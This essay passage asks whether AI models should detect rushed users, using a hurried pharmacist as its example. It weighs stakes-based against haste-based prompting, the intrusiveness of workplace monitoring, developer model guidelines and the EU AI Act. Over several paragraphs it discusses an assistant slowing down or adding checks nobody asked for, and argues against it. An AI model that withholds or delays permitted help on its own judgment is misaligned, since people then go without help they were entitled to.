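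The other reason is that someone else often bears the harm. If the pharmacist approves the wrong antibiotic, the patient suffers for a risk they never agreed to. The pharmacist can't claim a right to skip the check in the way that a freelance writer rushing to finish a blog post reasonably can.

This argument needs a threshold. Nearly all work affects somebody else, so the mere presence of a third party would otherwise justify slowing down almost everyone. The case for slowing someone down depends on whether the delegation is unsafe, which an assistant seldom knows enough to judge. It may not know that a second pharmacist reviews every order, or that a patient is waiting in pain for this one.

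AI may also help most when time is short. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, early access to a chatbot was associated with better essays when the time limit was ten minutes and worse ones when it was thirty. An assistant that became slower or less helpful under a deadline would do so when people may benefit from it most. In an emergency department, it could also delay correct treatment.

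A defender of adaptation can answer that an assistant can respond to rushed use without slowing anyone down. It could give the rushed pharmacist a shorter answer, with the claim that most needs checking at the top and the evidence beside it. It could run a check itself while the pharmacist reads, or list the unchecked items for review after the deadline. These responses avoid most of the harm from delay. They also weaken the case for detection, because many unhurried users would like them too.

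Some objections concern the monitoring itself. A log of every pause and unopened source would let a manager see who was tired, slow or skipping checks. Workers who know about the log may open sources without reading them, which would waste their time and make the signal useless. Detection may also be less accurate for people writing in a second language, who pause and type differently from native speakers.

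Developers could reduce these risks by processing the signals on the user's device and deleting them at the end of the session. For detectors in education, Davalos and Zhang propose that schools tell students what they log, show them the same timeline that teachers see, treat a flag as a reason for a conversation rather than a verdict, and measure false alarms in different groups before using the system. These rules would suit workplaces too, though employees have less freedom in a conversation with someone who decides their pay.

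A detector could tell managers how many sessions were rushed without naming the people involved. If it flagged a third of a pharmacy's sessions on Friday afternoons, the most likely cause would be the rota. Warning each pharmacist wouldn't change the rota, and an assistant that made rushed work somewhat safer might even make a manager more comfortable with rushed work. The most useful response to detected haste might therefore be to give the team more time.

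### Haste or stakes

An assistant could respond only to how much harm a mistake would do, regardless of the user's state. It can often infer this from the request, such as a question about a drug interaction or a command to delete customer records, without measuring how fast the user types.

To compare the two approaches, suppose that 10% of 10,000 sessions like those in the earlier example are high-stakes, that haste is equally common in all kinds of sessions, and that the assistant identifies the high-stakes ones perfectly.

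| Who gets a prompt | Prompts | Serious errors in unchecked work that a prompt could reach | Prompts per serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Users flagged as rushed | 2,150 | 4 | 538 |
| Users in high-stakes sessions | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
| Users who are both flagged and in high-stakes sessions | 215 | 4 | 54 |

An assistant that responds only to high stakes flags more of the serious errors than one that responds only to haste, with less than half as many prompts. Its prompts are also easier to explain. "This combination can cause a dangerous heart rhythm" gives the pharmacist a reason to look, but a pharmacist who is told "you seem to be in a hurry" may simply disagree.

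Using both signals cuts prompts by nearly four-fifths compared with using stakes alone, but misses one serious error in five. That might be worthwhile where people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. In a hospital pharmacy, for example, most questions are high-stakes, so using stakes alone would eliminate few prompts. In an office where one request in a hundred is high-stakes, using stakes alone would eliminate enough of them, and monitoring people for haste would add little.

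Stakes can also be hard to judge. A student revising for an exam and a pharmacist with a waiting patient may type the same question about two drugs. An assistant built into the pharmacy's ordering system would have the context to tell them apart, but a general chatbot might not. Asking the user is less intrusive than inferring the answer from their behaviour.

### What developers tell their models

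*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how its models should treat users. It tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, but also to give weight to their long-term wellbeing. It accepts reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it, but they may if they have said they want to improve their skills.

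One example in the document comes close to rushed use. A user says that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code. The model might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, without being paternalistic, but the document does not prescribe a response. It also treats excessive caution as a real downside and says the model should consider the wellbeing of people outside the conversation. These principles favour giving the pharmacist a quick answer that starts with the possible drug interaction, and do not obviously support making the pharmacist wait.

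Operators, the constitution's term for companies that build products on the model, can adjust many of the model's defaults, so a hospital could ask it to be stricter about prescriptions than it would be in a general chatbot.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (2025), calls the assistant a tool for empowering people and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. A pause that users could switch off would fit this approach more easily than a compulsory one. The edition also tells models to avoid encouraging emotional reliance, but that is a separate problem from users accepting answers unchecked.

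Some products already respond to long use or signs of tiredness. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions. These reminders depend on session length, so they reach careful users in long sessions but miss careless users in short ones. New cars in the European Union must have systems that warn drowsy drivers. Useful warnings are easier to design for drowsiness than for rushed chatbot use, because drowsiness is dangerous for every driver, whereas accepting an answer quickly is usually harmless. Claude Code's automatic mode, by contrast, assesses the risk of each command without considering the programmer's state.

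### Fatigue, stress and the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from its definition of "emotion", and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An employer may therefore use software to detect whether a pharmacist is tired, subject to other laws, but generally not whether the pharmacist is angry.

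A detector that inferred only "this user has little time" would probably fall outside the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work, because being short of time is neither an emotion nor a physical state. Inferring "this user is stressed" would be much riskier legally. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban say that its safety exception does not allow general monitoring of stress at work. The law might therefore treat two products that record the same keystrokes differently, depending on what each infers.

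According to the guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, which includes how a person types but not what they write. An assistant that responds to the words "I have five minutes" in a message is therefore less likely to fall under the ban than one that infers panic from typing rhythm or skin conductance.

An employer that avoids the ban still has duties. The Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. If a hospital's assistant reported to managers which pharmacists approved answers too quickly, it could fall into that class, which would require the hospital to tell staff and their representatives before using it. Those duties apply from December 2027 under the revised timetable. European data protection law already requires a lawful basis for collecting the logs. An assistant that used the signals only to rearrange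 its own answer, and kept no record of them, would raise far fewer of these problems.
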